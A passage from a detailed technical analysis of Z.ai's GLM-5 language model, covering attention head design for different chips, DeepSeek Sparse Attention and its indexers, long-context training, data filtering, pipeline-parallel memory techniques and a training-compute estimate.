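The comparison also has no row for GQA-8 with Muon Split, which might have widened the gap. Alibaba's Qwen team also splits its attention matrices by head, and reports in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that this improved both training loss and benchmark scores in a model without MLA. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization*, found a less favorable result with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Splitting by head lowered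 the loss faster at first, but ordinary Muon overtook it and finished at 3.2780 against 3.2799. The best version, at 3.2722, orthogonalized queries and keys in random groups of six heads. These differences are small, and GPT-2 doesn't use MLA either, so they are weak evidence about whether larger groups would have helped GLM-5.

Even if the remaining gap is real, GQA-8 stores 3.6 times as much per layer as MLA. With the same memory as MLA, GQA could keep only two key-value pairs per layer, and Zeng and colleagues don't report testing that version.

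### Fewer, larger heads for other chips

MLA-256 reduces the extra arithmetic in decoding. Zeng and colleagues increased the head size from 192 to 256 and cut the number of heads by a third, from 96 to 64 in GLM-5. The 192 is DeepSeek's full head size, 128 numbers from the latent plus 64 for position. Z.ai had already used heads of this shape in a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

During decoding, each head works on the latent, so it does 1,088 multiplications per cached token regardless of the head's size. Going from 96 heads to 64 cuts the total per layer from 104,448 to 69,632, which is still 2.8 times GLM-4.5's 24,576. Sparse attention limits how many cached tokens the model reads, but the computation for each one still depends on the number of heads.

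Because the heads are larger but fewer, training computation and parameter count stay roughly constant, though Zeng and colleagues describe them as constant. If the earlier version had DeepSeek's value size of 128, comparing two tokens in the expanded form took 96 × (192 + 128) = 30,720 multiplications and now takes 64 × (256 + 256) = 32,768, about 7% more. On the same assumption, the attention parameters in each layer rise from about 142 million to 165 million.

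The change also goes against an earlier finding in *GLM-4.5*, which reports that using many heads consistently improved scores on reasoning benchmarks, including BBH, though it didn't lower the training loss. In the new experiments, cutting the number of heads by a third lowered the BBH score by only 0.5 points, so the larger heads may have made up for most of the effect of having fewer.

Z.ai made the change for hardware reasons. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek chose its 128 heads to suit Nvidia's H800, the chip on which it trained DeepSeek-V3, and that number is wrong for other chips. Their argument depends on the ratio of a chip's computing speed to its memory speed. During decoding, the chip reads the cache from memory and does arithmetic on it. If the model needs more operations per byte than the chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck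 and the smaller cache no longer makes decoding faster.

With a 16-bit cache, Meng and Pan calculate about 242 operations per byte for DeepSeek's 128 heads. Their formula gives 181 for 96 heads and 121 for 64. They put the H800's balance point at 295, so DeepSeek's design uses most of the chip's computing power without exceeding it. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (StepFun, 2025) gives balance points of 175 for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 156 for Nvidia's older A800. On both chips, 96 heads would slightly exceed the balance point, while 64 would stay somewhat below it. The H20-3e's balance point is only 31, so computing power limits all three versions there, and cutting the number of heads by a third cuts the time spent on this part of the work by roughly a third.

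StepFun, a Chinese model developer, also estimated what attention costs on different chips when generating a million tokens with 8,000 tokens of context. Comparing its figures for DeepSeek-V3, which has 128 attention heads, and Kimi K2, which has 64, isolates the effect of head count fairly well, because the two models have the same cache size and number of layers.

| Chip | DeepSeek-V3 (128 heads) | Kimi K2 (64 heads) |
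|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | $0.054 | $0.051 |
| Nvidia H20 | $0.128 | $0.065 |
| Nvidia A800 | $0.114 | $0.057 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $0.113 | $0.057 |

Halving the heads saves almost no attention time on the H800 but about half on the other three chips, which fits Z.ai's argument. These estimates assume that every chip runs at its theoretical peak, so real savings could differ. They also assume an 8-bit cache, which halves the bytes to read and so doubles the operations per byte compared with a 16-bit cache. With an 8-bit cache, GLM-5's 64 heads need about 242 operations per byte, which again exceeds the balance points of the A800 and the Ascend 910B. On those chips, an 8-bit cache would still save memory, but it would cut attention time by less than half.

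## How sparse attention makes a 200,000-token context affordable

The compressed cache stores each earlier token in less memory, but with full attention the model would still have to read all of them for every new token. At the end of a 202,752-token conversation, it would read 202,752 latents in each of 78 layers. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) to read only about 1% of them. In each layer, a small scorer called the lightning indexer ranks all the tokens so far, and attention reads the top 2,048.

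### How the indexer picks tokens

DeepSeek tried DSA in an experimental model in September 2025 and described it in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An indexer has several small heads, 32 in GLM-5. For the current token $t$, each head $j$ has a query $q_{t,j}$ of 128 numbers and a weight $w_{t,j}$. Each candidate token $s$ has a single key $k_s$ of 128 numbers, which all the heads share. The indexer gives the candidate this score:

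$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a head that finds no match adds nothing. DeepSeek chose it because it runs fast. The layer then takes the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on their latents. (For reinforcement learning, Z.ai also had to make this selection deterministic.)

DeepSeek's report doesn't give the number of heads. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long contexts, lists 32 heads of 128 numbers each in the settings of GLM-5.2. GLM-5's indexers must be the same size, since 57 indexers of this size account exactly for the difference in parameter count between the two models.

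In a small example, again using "The river burst its", the indexer has two heads, uses vectors of two numbers and selects two tokens. The heads' queries for "its" are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), with weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Token | Key | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−1, 1) | −2 → 0 | 2 | 1 |
| river | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| burst | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 → 0 | 2 |
| its | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 → 0 | 0 |

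The layer keeps "river" and "burst". Full attention gave them weights of 0.61 and 0.22. With the other two tokens dropped, the softmax gives them 0.73 and 0.27. The result is similar but not identical, because the dropped tokens had 17% of the weight.

### What one token costs

The table compares full attention and DSA in a single layer when GLM-5 generates a token at the end of its maximum context, assuming 16-bit latents and 8-bit indexer keys.

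| Per layer, at 202,752 tokens | Full attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that the indexer scores | none | 202,752 |
| Tokens that attention reads | 202,752 | 2,048 |
| Multiplications in the indexer | none | 0.83 billion |
| Multiplications in attention | 14.12 billion | 0.14 billion |
| Data read from the cache | 234 MB | 28 MB |

DSA cuts the work of attention itself by a factor of 99, but the work of the whole layer by only about 14.5, because the indexer still has to scan the whole context. The indexer does almost six times as many multiplications as the attention step that follows. The computation still grows with the square of the text's length, but each comparison takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 69,632, a 17-fold reduction, and the indexer can do them at low precision.

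DSA doesn't shrink the cache either. Any later token might select any earlier one, so every latent has to stay in memory. At full length, the latents take up 18.2 GB, and the indexer keys add another 2.0 GB.

Zeng and colleagues report a much smaller saving than the table suggests. They write that DSA cuts attention computation by roughly 1.5 to 2 times on long sequences and handles 128K contexts at half the GPU cost. They don't explain how they arrived at these figures, but the difference is easier to understand for prefill, where a token has, on average, only half the prompt before it. Full attention can also use expanded keys and values in prefill, which takes 32,768 multiplications per comparison, while DeepSeek's version of DSA uses the absorbed form, which takes 69,632. The experts and other matrices take about 40 billion multiplications per token with either method.

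With all of this included, DSA reduces the whole model's arithmetic by a factor of 2.0 for a prompt of 65,536 tokens, 2.9 for 131,072 and 3.6 for 202,752. Processing time falls by less, because chips read scattered entries less efficiently than continuous blocks, so it is plausible that DSA halves the time at 131,072 tokens.

By the same count, DSA does more arithmetic than full attention for prompts below roughly 10,000 tokens. This is probably why DeepSeek handles short prompts differently. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that for these prompts, DeepSeek's software computes attention in the expanded form and masks out the tokens that the indexer didn't select.

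### Adding DSA to a trained model

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with full attention through pre-training and mid-training, then converted it to sparse attention using a two-stage process adopted from DeepSeek.

In the warm-up stage, the model keeps using full attention, and training changes only the indexers. Each indexer learns to imitate the attention in its own layer. The training software adds up the attention weights of all heads and rescales them to sum to one, which gives a target $p$. It turns the indexer's scores into a second distribution $\hat{p}$ with a softmax, and then measures how far apart the two are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

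$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{\hat{p}_s}$$

In the example, the target is (0.08, 0.61, 0.22, 0.08). The indexer's scores of 1, 2.5, 2 and 0 become (0.12, 0.52, 0.32, 0.04), which gives a loss of about 0.04, where an exact match would give zero.

In the sparse stage, attention reads only the selected tokens, and training adjusts all the parameters. The indexers still learn only from the KL loss, now calculated over the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learns from predicting the next token. The indexers need their own loss because a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which 2,048 tokens are selected, so they could learn almost nothing from the prediction loss.

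| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per step | 16 of 128K tokens | 14 of 202,752 tokens |
| Warm-up tokens | 2.1 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Highest warm-up learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Sparse training tokens | 943.7 billion | 20 billion |

GLM-5's warm-up was slightly larger than DeepSeek's, but its sparse stage was 47 times smaller. Zeng and colleagues found that training on 20 billion tokens, with the data and settings of mid-training, was enough to match the original model. They compared the two base models on four tests with 128K tokens of text. MQ-NIAH and MV-NIAH require a model to retrieve several facts hidden in a long text. SQuAD questions can be answered from a single passage, while HotpotQA questions require combining passages.

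| | MQ-NIAH | MV-NIAH | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (MLA) | 100.0 | 95.5 | 79.7 | 66.3 |
| DSA | 100.0 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

DSA is ahead on two tests, level on one and behind on one. However, the DSA model was trained on an extra 20 billion tokens, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention giving the full-attention model the same. The extra training could explain some of the gain on SQuAD. They also fine-tuned both models on the same example conversations and report that the two tied in training loss and on benchmarks, but they published only the loss curves.

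A trial on the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash measured how each stage affected scores on RULER, a collection of long-context tasks at different lengths. At 128K tokens, the model scored 79.21 with full attention and 71.35 after the warm-up. At 32K, the drop was smaller, from 92.96 to 90.09. Another 150 billion tokens of joint training brought the 128K score to within 0.35 points of the full-attention score and raised the scores at 16K, 32K and 64K slightly above their full-attention levels.

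This is good evidence that a model can adapt to DSA, but weaker evidence that 20 billion tokens are enough, because the trial used 7.5 times as many. A later experiment by Tsinghua and Z.ai slightly strengthens the case that 20 billion are enough. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, converted GLM-4.7-Flash with 1,000 warm-up steps and 4,000 sparse steps on fine-tuning data, and it scored close to a model with the full DSA training.

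### The alternatives Z.ai rejected

Z.ai also tested four forms of attention that need less computation on GLM-9B, an older model with 40 layers and grouped-query attention. In each test, half the layers kept full attention.

Two of the methods use sliding windows, in which each token attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. The simpler one alternates sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. The other searches for the layers that least need full attention. Z.ai ran this search once, on texts of 16K tokens, and used the resulting pattern at every length.

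The other two methods use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a matrix $S$ of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) updates the matrix for each token and reads from it with the query:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(\mathbf{1} - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ scales down the old contents, and $\beta$ sets how much the new value replaces the one stored for that key. The compute per token stays the same regardless of text length, but a fixed-size matrix can't keep every detail of a growing text. Z.ai's own variant, SimpleGDN, drops the gates and a small convolution, so it can reuse the trained query, key and value matrices without adding parameters.

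Without any retraining, alternating windows cut GLM-9B's RULER score at 128K from 75.28 to 6.51. The searched pattern kept 53.95, which shows how much the choice of layers matters. Zeng and colleagues then trained all four versions on 190 billion tokens. These are the scores at 128K:

| | RULER | MRCR | HELMET-ICL | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 75.28 | 35.39 | 77.36 | 65.83 |
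| Alternating windows | 44.93 | 28.83 | 63.52 | 39.33 |
| Searched windows | 69.59 | 33.58 | 74.60 | 51.17 |
| GDN | 64.00 | 30.22 | 74.84 | 56.17 |
| SimpleGDN | 67.03 | 31.27 | 81.84 | 58.50 |

MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar requests in a long conversation apart, and HELMET-ICL tests whether it can learn from many examples in the prompt. RepoQA tests whether it can find a function in a code repository from a description. SimpleGDN beats even full attention on HELMET-ICL, but every alternative to full attention loses at least 5.7 points on RULER and 7.3 on RepoQA.

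The results explain why Z.ai didn't want to put these methods into GLM-5, but they don't compare the methods directly with DSA. Z.ai tested DSA on GLM-4.7-Flash, which has a different architecture, and published no DSA result for GLM-9B. It also trained the four alternatives on sequences of only 64K tokens, so their 128K scores partly measure how well they extend to longer texts. At 64K, the searched windows were only 1.6 points behind full attention on RULER but 6.7 behind on RepoQA.

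### Is DSA lossless?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that DSA, unlike the alternatives, is "lossless by construction", and that it works in all layers "with no quality degradation". Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because once a text is longer than 2,048 tokens, each layer skips some of it for each query, and at 202,752 tokens it skips 99%.

Z.ai's own trial on GLM-4.7-Flash is the clearest evidence against the claim that sparse attention is lossless by construction. After the warm-up, the main model's parameters were unchanged and the only difference was that attention read the selected tokens instead of all of them, yet the score at 128K fell by 7.9 points. The model recovered because training adapted it to the selection.

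The drop on HotpotQA from 66.3 to 63.0 is weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but the rounded scores would fit a test with 300, in which case DSA got ten fewer right. That could easily be chance. If the drop is real, the 2,048-token limit is an unlikely cause, since the few passages needed for an answer should fit easily within it. The indexer more likely missed some of them, possibly because the second passage often looks relevant only once the model has used the first.

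Zeng and colleagues write that DSA doesn't discard long-range dependencies. The best argument for this claim, and what they seem to mean, is that DSA keeps every token in the cache at full detail, so a token that one layer skips can still be among the 2,048 selected in another layer or for the next query. A sliding window, by contrast, permanently cuts off a layer's access to older tokens, and linear attention blends them into a matrix from which the model can't always recover them.

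Attention is also concentrated enough that a good selection of tokens misses little. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with full attention, the tokens selected for one layer accounted for 93.2% of a neighboring layer's attention weight. Tokens selected for the layer itself should account for more, though not all of it.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that DSA does not seriously damage long-context ability. Its experimental DSA model scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, and Chatbot Arena users rated the two about equally. DeepSeek's long sparse training stage may have contributed to the gain, but any serious damage should still have been visible on AA-LCR.

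DSA can fairly be described as nearly lossless after training on the tasks tested so far. Zeng and colleagues make the stronger claim that DeepSeek's results prove 90% of attention entries in long contexts to be redundant. Equal benchmark scores show only that the model can do without those entries on the benchmarks. The tests above mostly involve finding a few facts in a long text. Tasks that depend on thousands of scattered tokens at once would be harder for DSA, and Z.ai has published no comparison with full attention on such tasks.

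### Why the indexer becomes the bottleneck

DSA saves computation elsewhere, but its indexers take up a growing share of what remains as the context gets longer. By the same count as before, they do 56% of GLM-5's multiplications when it writes a token at a context of 202,752 tokens, and would do 87% at a million tokens.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of removing indexers from their DSA version of GLM-4.7-Flash, running on Nvidia H100 chips. Reading a 200K-token prompt took 19.5 seconds with all the indexers, 13.7 with half of them and 10.7 with a quarter. Both reductions imply that the full set of indexers took almost 12 seconds, or 60% of the total. With a quarter of the indexers, the model also wrote 86 tokens per second at that length, up from 58 with all of them.

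IndexCache can remove so many indexers because neighboring layers select mostly the same tokens, with an overlap of 70 to 100%. A layer without an indexer reuses the selection from the last layer that has one but still computes its own queries and attention weights, so the layers don't all extract the same information from those tokens.

The choice of which indexers to keep makes a big difference. Bai and colleagues tested two methods on GLM-5 without retraining it. One keeps evenly spaced indexers, and the other is a greedy search that repeatedly removes the indexer whose absence raises the model's prediction loss the least. The results are averaged over five long-context tests, including GraphWalks, in which the model follows links through a graph described in the prompt.

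| Indexers kept | Choice of layers | Average | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 78.4 | 92.7 |
| Half | Evenly spaced | 78.1 | 90.2 |
| Half | Searched | 78.7 | 90.8 |
| A quarter | Evenly spaced | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| A quarter | Searched | 78.0 | 90.3 |

With a quarter of the indexers, GLM-5 ran at least 1.3 times as fast on contexts beyond 100K tokens. The searched patterns barely changed the average score because gains on other tests offset a drop of about two points on GraphWalks. One indexer in eight was too few for the smaller model, whose long-context average fell from 50.2 to 46.1 even with a searched pattern.

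Retraining makes the search unnecessary. Bai and colleagues trained each remaining indexer to imitate the attention of all the layers that use its selection, by averaging the KL losses for those layers. They proved that this has the same effect on the indexer as training it to imitate the layers' average attention. After this training, the smaller model scored 50.6 with an evenly spaced quarter of its indexers and 51.0 with all of them.

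### From 200,000 tokens to a million

GLM-5.2 applies the same idea under the name IndexShare. According to Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, each group of four layers shares one indexer, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. *LongStraw* reports 21 layers with an indexer and 57 without, which fits two extra indexers at the start, followed by 19 groups of four layers. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai introduced the sharing during mid-training, at a sequence length of 128K, so the model had time to adapt. Tencent has since used IndexShare in its Hy4 models, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes.

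The 2.9 figure refers to the whole model's arithmetic, and the real speedup is probably smaller. Counting multiplications gives a factor of 2.9 if exactly a quarter of the layers have indexers, and 2.7 with the 21 layers that actually have them.

Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.2* also calls the million-token context "lossless" and cites high rankings on benchmarks of long coding tasks, such as FrontierSWE, as support. These rankings show that the model is good at long projects, but they depend on much more than the ability to find a detail among a million tokens. GLM-5.3 has the same base model and therefore the same attention.

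Other developers are working on the same bottleneck. *LongCat Sparse Attention* also has groups of layers share one indexer and trains it on the whole group's attention. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) starts from a model that already uses DSA and retrains only the indexers to match the model's earlier selections. On DeepSeek-V3.2, its software runs attention and the indexer's scan in a single GPU program so that the two overlap.

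Sharing indexers saves little memory, however. At a million tokens, GLM-5.2's latents take up about 94 GB at 16 bits per number. In GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai changed the attention layers themselves. Of the model's 45 layers, 34 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention related to GDN, and 11 use MLA with DSA, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The linear layers mainly handle nearby text, and the sparse layers retrieve details from further back. To make the indexers in those 11 layers more efficient, Z.ai added IndexPool, which merges every four indexer keys into one by a weighted average.

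Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that, on average per layer, the model uses 3.0 times less attention computation than GLM-5.3 and has a KV cache 4.4 times smaller. Most of the memory saving comes from the linear layers, which leave only 11 of the 45 layers with a cache that grows with the context. If the latents are the same size in both models, this would account for a factor of 4.1. GLM-5.3-Flash also has 33 fewer layers than GLM-5.3, so its whole cache should be about 7.7 times smaller.

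Z.ai rejected linear attention for GLM-5 but used it for most of the layers in GLM-5.3-Flash. The GLM-9B experiments tested whether a model trained with full attention could switch to linear attention afterwards. GLM-5.3-Flash didn't have to switch, because it was pre-trained from scratch on 30 trillion tokens. Z.ai reports that its base model is competitive with GLM-5's on most benchmarks despite having less than half the parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash's cache per layer is still slightly larger than those of two other recent open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

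## Pre-training and mid-training on 28.5 trillion tokens

Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model on about 28.5 trillion tokens, 24% more than the 23 trillion it used for GLM-4.5. Almost 95% of GLM-5's tokens were in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Z.ai added longer sequences only in mid-training, in three steps.

| Stage | Sequence length | Tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4K | 27 trillion | 94.6% |
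| Mid-training, first stage | 32K | 1 trillion | 3.5% |
| Mid-training, second stage | 128K | 500 billion | 1.8% |
| Mid-training, third stage | 200K | 50 billion | 0.2% |

The stages add up to 28.55 trillion tokens, so at least one of the published figures must be rounded. The total counts repeated text each time the model processed it, so Z.ai had fewer than 28.5 trillion tokens of distinct text.

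Short sequences take less compute per token because full attention compares each token with all the text before it. At 4,096 tokens, these comparisons take about 13% as many multiplications as the 40 billion active parameters do. At 131,072 tokens they take four times as many, and at 202,752 more than six times. The last stage contains only about 250,000 full-length sequences. Zeng and colleagues report that this stage also improved performance on texts within 128K tokens but give no scores.

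Longer sequences can also require a change to RoPE, the rotary position encoding. When Z.ai extended GLM-4.5's sequences to 32K tokens, it raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows most of the rotations. RoPE rotates GLM-5's 64 positional numbers in pairs, and the slowest pair would complete a full turn after about 47,000 tokens at the lower base and about 4 million at the higher one. After a full turn, that pair alone can no longer distinguish a distant token from a near one. Zeng and colleagues list no change to the base, so GLM-5 presumably uses the higher one too.

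### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer, Muon, moves the parameters at each step. Z.ai raised it from 0 to 0.0002 in a short warm-up, then lowered it to 0.00004 over the rest of pre-training along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps since the warm-up and $T$ is the total number of decay steps. Halfway through the decay, the rate is 0.00012. In mid-training, the learning rate fell linearly from 0.00004 to 0.00001 and stayed there for the sparse-attention training that followed. GLM-4.5 started from a slightly higher peak, 0.00025, and ended at 0.000025.

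Z.ai had also tried a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. According to *GLM-4.5*, models trained this way scored lower on SimpleQA and MMLU, two tests of knowledge. Z.ai took this as a sign that the models had learned too little during the constant phase.

For GLM-4.5, Z.ai increased the batch size from 16 million to 64 million tokens over the first 500 billion tokens and then kept it constant. Z.ai used the same settings for GLM-5, so its pre-training took a little over 400,000 steps.

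### Web pages and rare facts

GLM-5's web data builds on the pipeline that Z.ai developed for GLM-4.5. That pipeline sorted crawled pages, most of them in English or Chinese, into buckets by quality score. Z.ai dropped the lowest bucket and repeated pages from the better ones, so GLM-4.5 trained on the best bucket more than three times. Some high-scoring pages were near-identical text generated from templates. MinHash, which finds duplicates by comparing short runs of words, couldn't remove them, so Z.ai used SemDedup, which compares embeddings (vectors that represent what a text is about).

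Z.ai added two classifiers for GLM-5. One uses sentence embeddings to find good pages that the standard classifiers miss. It is modeled on the classifier from DCLM, a public research project on selecting training data.

The other, a world-knowledge classifier, is used to find uncommon knowledge in pages of medium to low quality. For example, the only account of a 1952 flood in a small town might be on a badly formatted local-history page. An ordinary quality filter might reject the page, and the model would never learn about the flood. Z.ai developed the classifier using Wikipedia entries and examples labeled by a language model.

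GLM-5's base model recalls facts better than GLM-4.5's. It scored 36.0 on SimpleQA, up from 30.0, and 74.6 on the Chinese version, up from 70.1. However, GLM-5 also has twice as many parameters, and larger models generally recall more facts, so it is unclear how much the classifier helped.

### Code

Z.ai downloaded newer copies of public code and collected more web pages that contain code. After removing near-duplicates, it had 28% more unique code tokens than it had for GLM-4.5. It also fixed mismatched metadata in files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and identified each file's programming language more accurately. Z.ai uses a different quality model for each language, so a mislabeled file could get the wrong score. New classifiers cover less common languages such as Scala, Swift and Lua.

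Z.ai sorted code into three levels of quality, repeated the best and left out the worst, as it had for GLM-4.5. For GLM-4.5, it also applied fill-in-the-middle training to all source code. This method moves a passage from the middle of a file to the end and trains the model to predict it from the code on both sides. This is good practice for editing, where the code after a gap matters as much as the code before it.

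### Mathematics and science without synthetic text

For mathematics and science, Z.ai used web pages, books and papers, and improved the software that extracts text from web pages and PDFs. It then used language models to score the documents and kept only the most educational ones. It scored long documents in chunks and combined the results, which made the scores more accurate.

Zeng and colleagues state that they filtered the mathematics and science data strictly to avoid synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text. They don't mention this filter for the rest of the web data, which may still contain AI-written text. The company Andon Labs found that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes this as very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on outputs from leading companies'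 models, because AI-written web pages could have the same effect.

### Ten million issues and their fixes

Mid-training used data that resembles real software work. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in issues, and developers propose code changes in pull requests. Z.ai combined each issue with its matching pull request and relevant source files in one training sequence. Other sequences combined code files from the same repository or showed successive changes to them.

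Zeng and colleagues accepted more repositories than they had for GLM-4.5 but filtered individual issues more strictly. This makes sense because even an obscure project can contain a well-described bug, while famous projects have plenty of useless issues. They collected about 10 million pairs. After filtering, this part of the data had about 160 billion unique tokens, or roughly 16,000 per pair. Most pairs would therefore be too long for a pre-training sequence, but many would fit in a 32K-token sequence.

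*GLM-4.5* reports that Z.ai also changed how it packed documents into training sequences for mid-training. In pre-training, it cut documents off at arbitrary points, which it considered useful variation. In mid-training, it grouped documents so that each fit whole in a sequence, because a code fix is of little use without the code it changes.

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test on which GLM-5 scored 77.8%, also consists of public GitHub issues. Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing its tasks from the mid-training data, so the model may have seen some of the answers. They also report that GLM-5 solved 42.1% of tasks on SWE-rebench, which uses recent issues, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 43.8%. The gap is no wider than on SWE-bench Verified, so if GLM-5 benefited from having seen answers, Opus 4.5 probably did too.

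### Long documents, natural and synthetic

The natural part of the long-context data came from books, papers and long documents from the general data. Z.ai filtered them by length, duplication and perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 1/0.2 = 5. Very high values often indicate garbled text, and very low values indicate repetition. Z.ai also gave more weight to knowledge-rich fields.

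Few natural documents contain passages that depend on text 100,000 tokens earlier, so Z.ai allowed synthetic data here. One method, interleaved packing, combines very similar texts in a single sequence. For instance, three articles about floods could alternate paragraph by paragraph. To predict how the first article continues, the model has to find that article's earlier paragraphs among similar ones about other floods. Z.ai aimed to reduce models' common tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

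Z.ai also added synthetic records of agents at work, and used more of these and more long documents in the later stages. In the 200K stage, it included a small amount of data modeled on MRCR, a test of whether a model can tell apart similar requests in a long conversation. This may have improved GLM-5's recall in long conversations, but it makes MRCR a less reliable test of the model's general long-context ability.

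### Fitting the training run into memory

Training takes far more memory than running the finished model. In a common setup, each parameter needs 14 bytes: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, 4 for the gradient and 4 for Muon's running average. For 744 billion parameters, that is 10.4 terabytes, enough to fill 130 accelerators with 80 GB each, not counting the memory needed to process text.

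Z.ai therefore divided the model's layers into stages and spread them across chips, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each batch passes through the stages in small portions called microbatches, so the second stage can process one while the first starts on the next. Each chip holds several stages from different parts of the model, which reduces idle time. Z.ai also used data parallelism, in which several groups of chips hold copies of the same stages, train on different text and combine their gradients.

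The chip with the fullest memory limits the whole pipeline. The multi-token prediction (MTP) layer made memory use uneven because it needs an embedding table and an output layer as well as an ordinary layer. Z.ai put the MTP output layer on the last stage, where it shares parameters with the main output layer, and moved the rest of the MTP layer to the stage before.

Storing gradients was another problem, because each stage on a chip would normally need its own full-size buffer. Z.ai divided the stored gradients among the data-parallel copies and kept only two full-size buffers on each chip. While one buffer collects new gradients, the software combines and distributes those in the other. If a chip held eight stages and there were 64 copies, it would need space for 8/64 + 2 ≈ 2.1 full buffers instead of eight.

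Muon requires extra communication between chips because it orthogonalizes whole matrices, while each chip stores only pieces of them. Simple versions of Muon collect the full set of parameters on every data-parallel chip, which causes a spike in memory use and much unnecessary data transfer. In Z.ai's version, each chip collects only the parameters it is responsible for updating, and it computes while the data is still arriving.

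The intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, also take up memory because they are used again to compute gradients. For one sequence of 202,752 tokens, the input vectors to GLM-5's 78 layers alone take 194 GB at 16 bits per number. Activations accumulate most at the start of a batch, when the early stages have processed several microbatches and no gradients have come back yet. Z.ai moved activations to the servers' ordinary memory, layer by layer, and loaded them back just before they were needed. It discarded some others and recomputed them later.

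Finally, the output layer produces a score for each of the 154,880 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. At 32 bits per score, the scores for the longest sequences take up 126 GB. Z.ai split the sequence into chunks and computed the loss and gradients for one chunk before starting the next. With 16 chunks, the scores would take up 8 GB at a time.

### Keeping the chips busy

Even with several stages per chip, a pipeline has idle periods, or bubbles, while chips wait for each other. Z.ai filled some of them by splitting the backward pass into two parts. A stage first computes the gradients that the previous stage needs. It can compute the gradients for its own weights later, because they aren't used until the end of the step.

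Long texts also make chips wait, because two chips with the same number of tokens can have very different amounts of work. One sequence of 202,752 tokens takes about 20.6 billion comparisons per attention head, while six sequences of 32,768 tokens, almost as many tokens in total, take 3.2 billion. A chip with the short sequences would finish computing attention much sooner and then wait for the other.

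Z.ai reordered the sequences to even out the work and moved some of the attention computation between chips. It also used context parallelism, in which several chips share one sequence, and varied the number of chips per sequence. Eight chips might share a very long sequence while two share a shorter one. With a fixed number, either the longest sequences would not fit or the short ones would cause needless communication. Chips that share a sequence have to exchange queries, keys and values, so Z.ai overlapped the fast transfers within a server with the slower ones between servers.

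Zeng and colleagues describe the overhead of moving activations as near zero, but report no memory or speed measurements for any of these techniques. Their descriptions are clear enough for other engineers to imitate the techniques, but don't show which ones mattered most.

### About 7 × 10²⁴ operations

A common rule estimates training compute from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

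$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which makes six operations in all. For mixture-of-experts models, researchers count only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. For GLM-5, this gives:

$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (28.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}$$

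The same calculation for GLM-4.5 gives 4.4 × 10²⁴, so GLM-5 took about 55% more compute. The research group Epoch AI lists the same figure for GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, but its table has no compute estimate for GLM-5. It lists 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, nearly ten times the calculated figure for GLM-5.

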